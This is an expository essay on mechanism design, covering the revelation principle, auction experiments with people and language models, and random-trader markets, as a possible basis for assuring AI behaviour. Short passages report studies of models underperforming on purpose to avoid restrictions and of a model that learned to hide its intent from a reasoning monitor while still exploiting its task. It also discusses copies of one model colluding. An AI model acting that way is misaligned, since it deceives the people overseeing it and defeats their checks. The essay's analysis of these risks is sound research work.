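# Mechanism design as a precedent for assuring AI behaviour through incentives alone

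## What mechanism design assumes, and the claim made for AI

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, markets, votes and contracts so that people who follow their own interests bring about a result someone else wants. Such a set of rules, called a mechanism, turns what the participants say or do into outcomes and payments. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the field's foundations. The participants they studied were people and firms. Novikov (2026) observes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that since 2023 AI systems have also become participants, and sometimes designers.

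Some economists and computer scientists now want to use mechanism design for assurance, meaning reasons to believe in advance that an AI system will behave acceptably. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) compare the designer with an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory explanation of how human brains make choices. They propose to work with AI systems in the same way, through preferences, beliefs and incentives, without addressing what happens inside the network. Another group, of computer scientists, proposed in May 2026 to train a coding model and its auditor by rewarding both. They cite markets, which produce useful behaviour although nobody inspects the traders' moral character.

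Researchers understand the insides of large neural networks poorly, so a method that didn't need that understanding would be very valuable. Neither group says that incentives are enough by themselves. Bergemann and colleagues call the study of a network's inner workings complementary to their own, and the computer scientists grant that a model's values matter as well. The appeal to markets is also conditional. According to Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, economists broadly agree that the market is the best mechanism when there are so many buyers and sellers that none has much power, and when nobody's consumption, production or information affects anyone else's. A company that sets two of its models to check each other's work meets neither condition, because the participants are few and the harm from bad work falls largely on people outside the arrangement.

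### Reaching a goal without the facts

A parent wants to divide a cake between Alice and Bob so that each child believes it has at least half. Cutting down the middle may fail, because the children may not value the cake as the parent does. *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) gives an old solution, which goes back at least to the biblical story of Abraham and Lot dividing their grazing land. Bob cuts and Alice chooses. Bob expects Alice to take the bigger piece, so he cuts two pieces he considers equal, and Alice takes the one she prefers. Each child then believes it has at least half, even though the parent never learns how either child values the cake and neither child cares about fairness. The parent still relies on each child wanting more cake, Bob thinking one step ahead, and Alice taking only one piece.

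Hurwicz came to the general problem through a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planning could do as well as free markets, while Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises held that it could not, and both sides left their central terms too vague to settle the question. Hayek added in 1945 that knowledge of what people want and own is scattered among them, so economic institutions should be compared by how well they communicate it. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits Hurwicz with leading the economists who put this idea into mathematics. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of messages and a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In 1972 he considered the possibility that people send false messages. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *The design of resource allocation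 mechanisms*, explain the word "design" by saying that economists had traditionally treated the economic system as given, and that it was now the unknown to solve for.

The first general answer, Hurwicz's theorem of 1972, was discouraging. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) presents it for a standard economy in which people exchange goods. No mechanism in such an economy can always exhaust the gains from trade while also being strategy-proof and satisfying the participation constraint. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other participants do. The participation constraint requires that joining leave nobody worse off than staying out. Economists have since done much work on how close a mechanism can come to meeting all these demands if truth-telling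 need only be the best choice against the behaviour one expects from others.

### A sale in which lying pays

Myerson illustrates the difficulty with one seller, one buyer and a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows its own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A participant's type is what it privately knows about itself, namely its preferences, its information and, for AI agents, its abilities. The type space is the set of types, with their beliefs, that the designer considers possible. Here it contains two types of seller and two types of buyer, with those even odds as their beliefs.

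A mediator privately asks the buyer and the seller what the item is worth to them. If the buyer's figure is higher, the mediator recommends a sale at the midpoint of the two.

| | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $0 | sale at $10 | sale at $50 |
| Seller reports $80 | no sale | sale at $90 |

Suppose the buyer is honest. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 or $50 with equal chances, an average of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, half the time there is no sale and half the time the price is $90, an average of $45. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone, so honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium here. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest participation is each participant's best choice, given what it expects of the others. Splitting the difference looks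 fair, but it is not incentive compatible.

These rules do have equilibria, but all of them involve lying. In one, the buyer always reports a value of $20 and the seller reports honestly. A seller who values the object at $0 can either sell to this buyer at $10 or not sell at all, so it tells the truth. A buyer who values the object at $100 gains $45 on average by lying, when honesty would bring an average of $30. The object is sold for $10 whenever the seller's value is $0. A seller with a value of $80 and a buyer with a value of $100 never trade, although both could gain.

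### The revelation principle

Suppose both sides still report to the mediator, but the mediator now enters "$20" for the buyer whatever the buyer reports. The buyer no longer has any reason to lie, because the mediator already tells the lie that served it best. The seller's situation is unchanged. Both can be honest, and every combination of types leads to the same sale as before, or to no sale if there was none before.

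The trick works for any mechanism. In any equilibrium of a mechanism, a participant of type t sends some message m(t). In a new mechanism, participants can instead report their types to a mediator, who sends m(reported type) under the old rules on their behalf. Reporting a false type t′ then has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the old mechanism. A participant of type t could already have sent m(t′) and would have done no better by it, so the truth is now a best report. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The revelation principle states this result generally. For any mechanism, there is another that achieves the same equilibrium outcome by asking participants for their types and making honesty optimal. Myerson's version also covers hidden actions. The mediator then recommends what each participant should do, and the incentives must make obedience optimal as well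 as honesty. Bergemann and colleagues need this wider version because AI agents write code and place trades as well as make reports.

The principle lets designers consider only mechanisms that ask for types and make honesty optimal, because if none of these reaches the goal, no other rules will. For the sale, Myerson works out the best such mechanism among those that treat the two sides alike. A $0 seller and a $100 buyer always trade, at $50. A $0 seller and a $20 buyer trade at $20, and an $80 seller and a $100 buyer trade at $80, but in these two cases the mediator blocks the sale one time in six. Blocking some sales removes the incentive to lie. If such pairs always traded, a $0 seller would average $40 by lying and $35 by telling the truth, whereas with the one-in-six risk both averages are $33.33. As a result, a sale both sides would have liked fails to happen one time in twelve.

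### One good equilibrium among several

The proof of the revelation principle starts from one equilibrium and shows that a mechanism with truthful reporting can reproduce it. It doesn't rule out other equilibria that the participants might settle on instead. For example, the split-the-difference rules have a second equilibrium that mirrors the one above, in which the seller always says $80, the buyer is honest, and every sale takes place at $90. The rules don't determine which of the two will occur.

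Even the repaired mechanism has this weakness. When the seller is honest, a $100 buyer averages $33.33 whether it tells the truth or claims $20, so it loses nothing by always claiming $20. The $0 seller's best reply is still to tell the truth, so this is also an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one in three mutually beneficial sales fails, instead of one in twelve.

Economists therefore distinguish partial from full implementation. In Novikov's definitions, partial implementation requires at least one equilibrium that gives a right outcome for every combination of types. Full implementation requires the equilibrium outcomes to be exactly the right ones, with no bad equilibria. Novikov compares Western mechanism design with a Russian school that has worked on the same problems since 1969. That school calls its usual assumption the benevolence hypothesis, under which a participant who is indifferent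 between two actions takes the one the designer prefers. Sometimes a designer can remove the need for this assumption by accepting slightly more failures. If the mediator in the sale lets the doubtful pairs trade four times in five instead of five in six, telling the truth becomes strictly better for the $0 seller whatever the $100 buyer does, and for the $100 buyer whatever the $0 seller does. The bad equilibrium disappears, and the failure rate rises only from one in twelve to one in ten.

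Some goals cannot be fully implemented, meaning that no mechanism can ensure that every equilibrium gives a right outcome. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for Alice and Bob. Oil is the right choice in the first state of the world, and nuclear power is right in the second. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority doesn't. Bob ranks the fuels the same way in both states. Alice always likes gas best and oil second, but she ranks nuclear power below coal in the first state and above it in the second. If a pair of strategies is an equilibrium that yields oil in the first state, it is also an equilibrium in the second, because gas is still the only fuel Alice prefers to oil and Bob's ranking hasn't changed, so neither has gained a reason to switch strategies. The mechanism can therefore yield oil when nuclear power is the right choice. Maskin proved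 in 1977 that full implementation always requires a condition that this goal fails: if a right outcome has not dropped below any alternative in anyone's ranking, it must stay right.

Bergemann and colleagues mostly settle for partial implementation and leave full implementation, including the deterrence of collusion, to later work. This is normal practice in economics, but it provides little assurance, because the existence of a good equilibrium is no reason to expect agents to reach that one rather than another.

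### How training makes a participant

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights; a large language model has billions of them. Training begins with the network predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. A program compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, then adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more likely. After a huge number of these steps, the developers turn to reinforcement learning. The network writes answers or carries out tasks, and a person, a second model or an automatic test gives each attempt a score, called the training reward. The procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent and low-scoring behaviour rarer.

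Training uses the reward to change the network's weights, which leaves the network with certain dispositions. The network does not receive the reward as a worker receives a wage. An economist who treats the network as a participant assigns it a payoff, which represents whatever it in fact pursues. This payoff can differ from the training reward because networks with quite different aims may earn the same reward. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. A network that aims to write correct programs will score well, and so will one that aims to pass whatever tests it meets. Their behaviour differs only where the tests are missing or faulty. Bergemann and colleagues cite this possibility, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization, as one reason a designer cannot infer a system's preferences from its specification.

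A designer can therefore apply incentives to an AI system at two points. The first is when the finished model is in use. Its weights stay fixed, and the designer changes its circumstances, such as which tools it may use, what a payment depends on, and what follows a failed check. For this to work, the model has to notice the incentive, understand it, and have a payoff that the incentive affects. Some models evidently do. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models responded to an incentive in the wrong direction, by underperforming on purpose after learning that a high score would bring restrictions on them.

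The other place is training, where a reward changes the network whether or not the network understands rewards. If checkers catch only some misconduct, training removes what they catch and leaves the rest, which can look cunning without any plan behind it. In one experiment that Bergemann and colleagues cite, developers trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent while it continued to exploit the task. Their theory treats both routes as a single kind of misreporting. The routes are harder to merge for assurance, because an economic theorem takes participants as given and derives what they will do under the rules. That fits a model in use, but during training the rules also shape the participant.

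### Five assumptions

The results of mechanism design depend on five assumptions, which people and firms satisfy well enough in many markets. Trained participants, meaning neural networks acting in a mechanism, may satisfy some of these assumptions but not others.

1. Participants pursue their payoffs competently. Bob must foresee Alice's choice, and the $0 seller must work out which report earns more. Economists usually answer that nobody need calculate anything, so long as choices are consistent enough for some payoff to describe them. Bergemann and colleagues offer this reading for AI, with "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour, and they expect commercial pressure to make systems more coherent. That is a forecast. Where behaviour shifts with the wording of a request, an incentive has nothing steady to act on.

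2. The designer knows the type space. Myerson's five times in six comes straight from the four possible values and the even odds. If three buyers in five, and not one in two, value the object at $100, the same rules make lying pay: a $0 seller averages $40 from the lie and $36.67 from the truth. An auctioneer can often estimate such odds from past sales. The developer of a new model has no comparable record of what it may want or be able to do.

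3. Someone outside enforces the rules. Economists sometimes call equilibria self-enforcing, since nobody gains by departing alone. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, denies it. A participant may have nothing to gain from another legal move and plenty to gain from an illegal one, and the game that people really play contains both. Outside enforcement is a power beyond the participants' reach that collects payments, applies penalties and keeps the rules as written. It can be as simple as the spikes at a car park's exit that slash the tyres of anyone leaving the wrong way. It can also fail altogether, as it did under Prohibition. An AI agent with access to the computer that records its score has moves that no designer listed. Hurwicz's answer to the question in his title relies on voters who can dismiss corrupt officials and on the occasional official too upright to be corrupt,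 and it is unclear what plays either part when the overseers are AI models themselves.

4. Preferences are fixed beforehand. Hurwicz counts preferences among the data of the problem, along with technology and resources, and keeps them strictly apart from the rules, which people can change. A new law alters what an action brings; it leaves alone what the citizen wants. A training reward respects no such boundary.

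5. Participants reach the intended equilibrium and do not collude. The definition of equilibrium excludes only gains from departing alone, so two participants who move together may well profit. They may not even need an agreement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes auctions of divisible goods, first analysed by Robert Wilson in 1979, in which bidders share out the goods at a very low price, each bidding hard for its own expected share and so deterring the others from reaching for more. Paul Klemperer found the same pattern in the British electricity market. Private communication matters as well. Myerson's repaired mechanism works only if each trader reports without knowing what the other has said: a $0 seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would average $66.67 by claiming $80, against $50 for the truth. Two copies of one model have the same weights, and each may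 be able to predict the other's report without exchanging a word.

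## The second-price auction: do bidders see that truth pays?

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value for the object is a dominant strategy in this auction, and the proof takes only a few lines. The auction is therefore an easy test of the assumption that participants pursue their payoffs competently. People who fail to find the best bid here will probably also fail to find the best choice when it depends on what others do.

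### Why truth pays

A bidder values an object at $10 but does not know what the others will bid. The highest rival bid might be $8 or $12.

| Bid | Highest rival bid is $8 | Highest rival bid is $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing |
| $10 | wins at $8, gains $2 | loses, gains nothing |
| $13 | wins at $8, gains $2 | wins at $12, loses $2 |

If the highest rival bid is $8, every bid above $8 wins at that same price. The bidder, who values the object at $10, gains nothing by bidding more than that, and gives up a $2 gain by bidding $7. If the highest rival bid is $12, the bidder can win only by paying $2 more than the object is worth. Smaller lies change the outcome less often, but they never help. A bid of $9 misses a bargain if the highest rival bid is between $9 and $10, a bid of $11 overpays if it is between $10 and $11, and otherwise neither bid changes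 the result.

Let v be the bidder's value, b its bid and r the highest rival bid. The bidder gains v − r if b is above r, and nothing if b is below r. Its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Winning is worthwhile when r is less than v, and a bid of v wins in exactly those cases.

A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is much harder for bidders. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing even if it wins, so it has to bid less, by an amount that depends on the competition. If all values between zero and some maximum are equally likely, and nobody minds risk, the equilibrium bid for a bidder with value v among n bidders is v(n − 1)/n. Someone with a value of $10 should bid $8 against four rivals and $9 against nine. A bidder therefore needs to know how many rivals there are and how their values are distributed, and has to trust them to reason in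 the same way. In the second-price auction none of this matters, and neither does the bidder's attitude to risk. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) quotes Vickrey on the "considerable saving in mental strain".

The designer also has less work to do, because Vickrey's rule, unlike Myerson's repaired mechanism, does not depend on the odds of each value. The rule has other equilibria. In one, a single bidder bids $100 and everyone else bids nothing, so the object may not go to the bidder who values it most. But bidders who recognise their dominant strategy have no reason to bid like this unless they have made a deal. The rule also depends on an honest auctioneer. An auctioneer who has seen a bid of $10 could invent a rival bid of $9.99 to raise the price, and Li points out that such fake bids are hard to prevent without third-party verification.

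The bidder then only has to know what the object is worth to it and choose the bid that is best for it.

### How people bid

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested people on this in 1987 by comparing the sealed second-price auction with an ascending auction. In an ascending auction the price rises until one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Choosing when to drop out is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid, and the dominant strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value, so in theory the two auctions end at the same price. In the laboratory, the sealed auctions ended about 11% above the predicted price. In the ascending auctions people overbid for a few rounds and then settled on the dominant strategy.

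*Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) reported a larger experiment in which business and economics students at the University of Houston bid for real money in groups of five or ten. The experimenters gave each student a random value between $0 and $28.30 and revealed all the bids and values after every round. With five bidders, 67.2% of bids in the second-price auction were above the bidder's value, 27.0% were within five cents of it and 5.7% were below it. With ten bidders, the shares were 57.9%, 32.5% and 9.6%. Practice hardly helped, and only 2 of 21 students finished a series with five or more exactly truthful bids in a row.

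Kagel and Levin attribute overbidding to weak feedback. A high bid seems to improve the chance of winning at no cost, because somebody else's bid sets the price, and usually nothing happens to correct this impression. In groups of five, winners lost money about one time in four. In an ascending auction, by contrast, anyone who stays in after the price passes their value and wins is certain to lose money.

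The same experiment also offers some support for relying on incentives. When the winner paid its own bid, about 90% of bids were below value. When the winner paid only the third-highest bid, a rule under which bidders should in theory bid above their value, between 85% and 90% of bids were above value. The payment rule moved most people in the right direction, even though few found the exact strategy. That is often good enough for selling things, but it is less reassuring when a plan relies on honest reports from each participant.

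*“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, provides evidence from a setting where careers were at stake, so participants had more reason to try hard than students playing for about $24. Since 2014, graduate programmes in psychology in Israel have admitted students through a procedure based on deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list of programmes, and a computer first sends every application to the applicant's top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the others, whose applications move on to their next choices. This repeats until there are no more rejections. A rejection does not harm an applicant's chances further down the list, so a truthful list is a dominant strategy. The organisers told applicants this in many ways and gave them plenty of time.

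Normally nobody can check whether such lists are truthful, because only the applicants know what they want. In Israel, however, some programmes offered both funded and unfunded places, and applicants ranked them separately. Funding came with no conditions and was a mark of distinction, and the lists stayed private, so applicants had no apparent reason to prefer an unfunded place. Yet of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could be checked, 137 (19.5%) either ranked an unfunded place above the funded place in the same programme or left the funded place out.

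Some of these may not strictly be mistakes, because an applicant with no chance of funding loses nothing by ranking it last. Weaker applicants misreported more, and those whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to misreport. But Hassidim and colleagues estimate that a non-negligible number of applicants lost funding because of their lists, and they think the most likely explanation is that people misunderstood the rules. They also cite a survey of American medical students by Alex Rees-Jones, in which 17% of 579 respondents admitted that their list for a similar match did not give their true order of preference.

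### Making the best choice obvious

Li wanted to explain why people do so much better in an ascending auction than in a sealed one, although both have the same dominant strategy. He compares a strategy with each alternative at the earliest point where the two require different actions. The strategy is obviously dominant if, in every comparison, its worst possible outcome from that point is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

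In an ascending auction at a price of $6, the bidder with a value of $10 gains nothing by leaving. Staying, with a plan to leave at $10, also gains nothing at worst, and may gain something. Once the price is above $10, staying gains nothing at best. At each price the bidder can see what to do without considering what the others might be planning. In the sealed auction, the bidder has to choose between bidding $10 and bidding $11 before seeing any rival's bid. The best outcome of bidding $11, winning at a very low price, is better than the worst outcome of bidding $10, which is losing. Truthful bidding is still dominant, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case, holding the rivals' bids fixed each time.

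People find this kind of reasoning difficult. Li models the difficulty with an agent who knows every outcome that each action might lead to but cannot connect the outcomes of different actions. This agent knows that a bid of $11 might win at $8 and that a bid of $10 might lose, but cannot infer that whenever $11 would win at $8, $10 would too. Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones this agent can recognise as dominant.

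He then ran a laboratory experiment with three pairs of mechanisms. The mechanisms in each pair were both strategy-proof and led to the same outcomes in theory, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obvious version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback. In the sealed second-price auction, about half of the bids were truthful and about 40% were too high.

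Many useful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li showed that for problems like the sale of a single object, the only candidates are essentially ascending auctions and their close relatives. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that deferred acceptance has no such version in general. Where an obviously strategy-proof version does exist, it also helps with enforcement. Li proved that the organiser can run it by making only promises whose violation each participant could detect alone. Bidders would therefore no longer need an outside auditor to remove the worry about the invented bid of $9.99.

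Standard theory treats ascending and sealed auctions as equivalent. Li's definition refers only to outcomes, but the reason for preferring the ascending auction is a hypothesis about what participants find hard to think through. Mechanism design appealed to Bergemann and colleagues because an auctioneer could do without a model of participants' reasoning, but a designer who follows Li needs one again. The hypothesis may be incomplete even for people. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in 2022 that people bid more truthfully in a sealed auction if the instructions merely describe it as an ascending one. Li's theory cannot account for this, since the bidders still submit a single sealed bid.

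### Varian's software agents

The economist Hal Varian proposed at a workshop on electronic commerce that if the trouble is human reasoning, machines might do better. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, Varian (1995) agreed with critics who had attacked game theory for its "hyper-rational" view of people, but suggested that the theory might be most useful for programs, since software presumably computes much better than people do.

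Varian worried that a program acting for its owner could give away the owner's secrets. A program that shops for its owner has to know the most the owner would pay, and a seller who discovered that figure could charge all of it. A program that sells for its owner and accepts any offer above a secret minimum can also be exploited, since a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer in small steps until the program accepts. Varian saw this as an argument for Vickrey's rule and its generalisations, under which an agent can safely reveal its value. He granted that the rule does not maximise the seller's revenue, as New Zealand's government learned when it sold radio spectrum by second-price auction without a minimum price. He also warned that records of past behaviour could reveal an owner's values, which a rule that protects honesty within one auction does not prevent.

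Varian's suggestion is clearly right about the programs of 1995. A programmer who understands Vickrey's argument can supply the competence by writing a program that bids its owner's value and so never overbids. A language model's bidding rule comes from training on human text and whatever rewards followed, and nobody writes it, so the way to find out how the model bids is to let it bid.

### Language models as bidders

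In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in auctions that economists had earlier run with people. Three copies of the same model bid against one another, each with a random value between $0 and $49. The prompt explained the rules and told the model that its top priority was to maximise its expected profit. Each auction stood alone, so the models had no chance to learn by trial and error as pricing algorithms do.

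The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The figures for people are approximate because they were reconstructed from published summaries of older experiments.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Usual error in second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | too low |
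| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | almost none |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | too low |

The more capable models clearly did better. Llama-3-8B, a small model, did very poorly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without long reasoning, were roughly as accurate as people, though two of the three erred in the opposite direction from people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was nearly perfect, even in the first-price auction, where the calculation is harder.

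The ascending auction, a format designed around a human weakness, helped the middle group as it helps people. In a version where the bidders' values were related, GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% with sealed bids to 0.8%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 9.6% to 5.7%. But GPT-5-mini, the best bidder in the group, produced no usable bids in this format. It stated the dominant strategy at once and then never completed the procedure of deciding again at each price.

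GPT-5-mini also did much worse when the object had the same value for every bidder and each saw only a rough estimate of it. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and a careful bidder has to allow for this. GPT-5-mini missed the benchmark by 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. Vickrey's argument doesn't apply here, because it assumes that bidders know what the object is worth to them. An AI agent that buys data or computing time for its owner will often have only an estimate.

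Models of similar age can differ sharply. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares two of Meta's Llama models in one strategy-proof mechanism, with 30 runs each. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout and in one with Llama 3.1 8B. The outcome was efficient in every run with both models. Slightly false bids often do no harm, because the right bidder can still win. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because the software that read its answers picked out the wrong number.

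All these tests leave out part of what assurance requires. In laboratory experiments with people, subjects already want the money they are paid. Here the profit is a number in a prompt, and Shah and colleagues also explicitly instruct the model to maximise it. A truthful bid shows that the model can work out which bid serves a given aim, but not that it would pursue that aim if nobody had named it or if it had another aim of its own.

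### How far wording moves the bids

Vickrey's argument depends only on the rules, so two accurate descriptions of the same rules should lead to the same bids, but with language models they often don't. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed second-price auction but told the models to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of an ascending auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.1%, but the share of its bids within 2% of the true value dropped from 28% to 7%. Its errors had been mixed under the original description, and under the new one it consistently bid slightly too low.

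In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tried many more wordings on the same three models and a fourth, Gemma 3 27B. Values were again between $0 and $49. The researchers measured the average gap between bids and values before and after adding text to the prompt.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
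| The outcomes of winning and losing, laid out as two paths | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Think about the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Think about what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| You dislike risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Explaining the key fact helped, though the evidence is only moderately strong after allowing for the twenty wordings the researchers tried. Advice to think about rivals made bidding worse, perhaps because rivals are irrelevant to the best bid. The last line is the most troubling for a designer. Truthful bidding is dominant for cautious and reckless bidders alike, so changing the attitude to risk should have had no effect, but a prompt to seek risk led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 above its value on average. People routinely give the AI agents they deploy some kind of character, and a designer who relies on strategy-proofness cannot assume that this is harmless.

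The models' written plans suggest where the errors come from. Zhu and colleagues asked for a short plan before each bid, and the most common one was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o gave such a plan in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, although in third-price auctions it should have bid above its value. It seems to have had one habit for auctions in general, which the payment rule barely affected. The students in Houston overbid, but they did respond to the payment rule.

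The plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. The models bid better after reading that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, yet none of the 600 plans repeated this point. Advice to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. Checking whether an agent has understood a mechanism therefore requires looking at what it does.

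The same four models also misreported in deferred acceptance, putting between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order even though the prompt gave them their own true ranking. Adding a sentence explaining that a rejection only redirects an application cut the average from 4.2% to 0.2%. Although the Israeli organisers had explained at length that honesty was best, a fifth of the lists they could check were still false. The models had no hopes or fears about the outcome, which may be one reason why such a short explanation worked for them.

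Stronger models bid almost truthfully when the rules are given in the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues ran the sealed second-price auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average error was three cents. Many of the models' plans contained a correct proof that truthful bidding is dominant. Newer models will probably do at least as well. This evidence suggests that Varian's guess of thirty years ago was about right for a bidder that knows its value and reads a familiar description of the rules.

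The researchers then changed the description of the auction but not its rules. The new prompt said that the other bids set a "price to win", which the winner pays. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, far worse than the weaker models' errors under the ordinary wording. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid accordingly, even though this was a second-price auction. A similar rewording had no reliable effect on people when Gonczarowski and two colleagues tried it, so neither a trial with human bidders nor a test of Claude Sonnet 5 under the usual wording would have revealed this failure.

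## The double auction: efficient trade between random traders

A designer who cannot count on every participant to find its best bid could look for rules that work even when participants bid badly. The best evidence that such rules exist comes from the double auction, a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory double auction with programs that picked prices at random, and the market did about as well as before.

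### The market and how to measure it

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, the prices at which they are willing to sell. In the continuous version, which many stock exchanges use, anyone can post at any time while the market is open. A new bid must be higher than the current best bid, and a new ask must be lower than the current best ask. When a bid reaches an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was posted first. In many experiments, the computer then deletes all other bids and asks, and everybody starts again.

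*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) describes the classic test, which Vernon Smith published in 1962. Smith gave each of 11 buyers a value and each of 11 sellers a cost, and nobody knew anyone else's figure. Economic theory predicts that goods will trade at the price where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. In this market that price was $2.00, with six units sold. In the first trading period the participants made five trades, all below $2.00. Over the next four periods, prices and the number of trades moved steadily closer to the prediction, although no participant could have calculated it. Later experiments gave the same result with as few as three to five traders on each side.

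Economists judge such a market by its efficiency, which is the gains from trade it realises divided by the largest possible gains. Suppose each of these six people wants to trade one unit.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' values | $100 | $80 | $50 |
| Sellers' costs | $20 | $40 | $70 |

The gains are largest if the $100 and $80 buyers trade with the $20 and $40 sellers. The buyers' values add up to $180 and the sellers' costs to $60, so the four gain $120 between them, whoever trades with whom. The price doesn't affect this total, because it only moves money from one trader to another. At any price between $50 and $70, exactly these four people want to trade.

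Efficiency can fall even if nobody makes a loss. If the $100 buyer and the $20 seller trade but the $80 buyer and the $40 seller fail to agree, the market achieves $80 of the possible $120 in gains, or 67%. Or the $50 buyer may trade first and buy from the $20 seller. If the $100 buyer then buys from the $40 seller and the $80 buyer from the $70 seller, there are three profitable trades instead of two, but the total gain is only $100, or 83%. Efficiency also doesn't depend on who gets the gains, so a market in which sellers get all of them can still be 100% efficient.

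### One line of code

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the experiment began with a course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. The students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of their teacher's, so Sunder and Gode wrote one with a strategy that took a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not try to make money. A market of 12 copies was about 99% efficient, virtually the same as the students trading by hand. Gode and Sunder assumed that their software was faulty and spent months looking for the error, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

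For the published study, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) added a program that could pick any price up to $200, even one that meant a loss. They compared the two programs with graduate business students under five patterns of supply and demand. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) gives these approximate results.

| Traders | Efficiency |
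|---|---|
| Business students | 99% |
| Random programs that may not trade at a loss | 99% |
| Random programs that may trade at a loss | 90% |

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction owes its efficiency largely to its structure, whatever the motivation, intelligence or learning of the traders.

### Why a ban on losses does so much

In a modified example, the $50 buyer values the unit at only $10 and the $70 seller has a cost of $110. If random traders may make losses, all three units will eventually change hands. The buyers' values total $190 and the sellers' costs $170, so the gain is $20 out of a possible $120, or 17%. If the traders may not make losses, the $10 buyer cannot meet any seller's cost and no buyer can pay $110. The other four can trade only with one another, and given enough time they realise the full $120, whatever prices they trade at.

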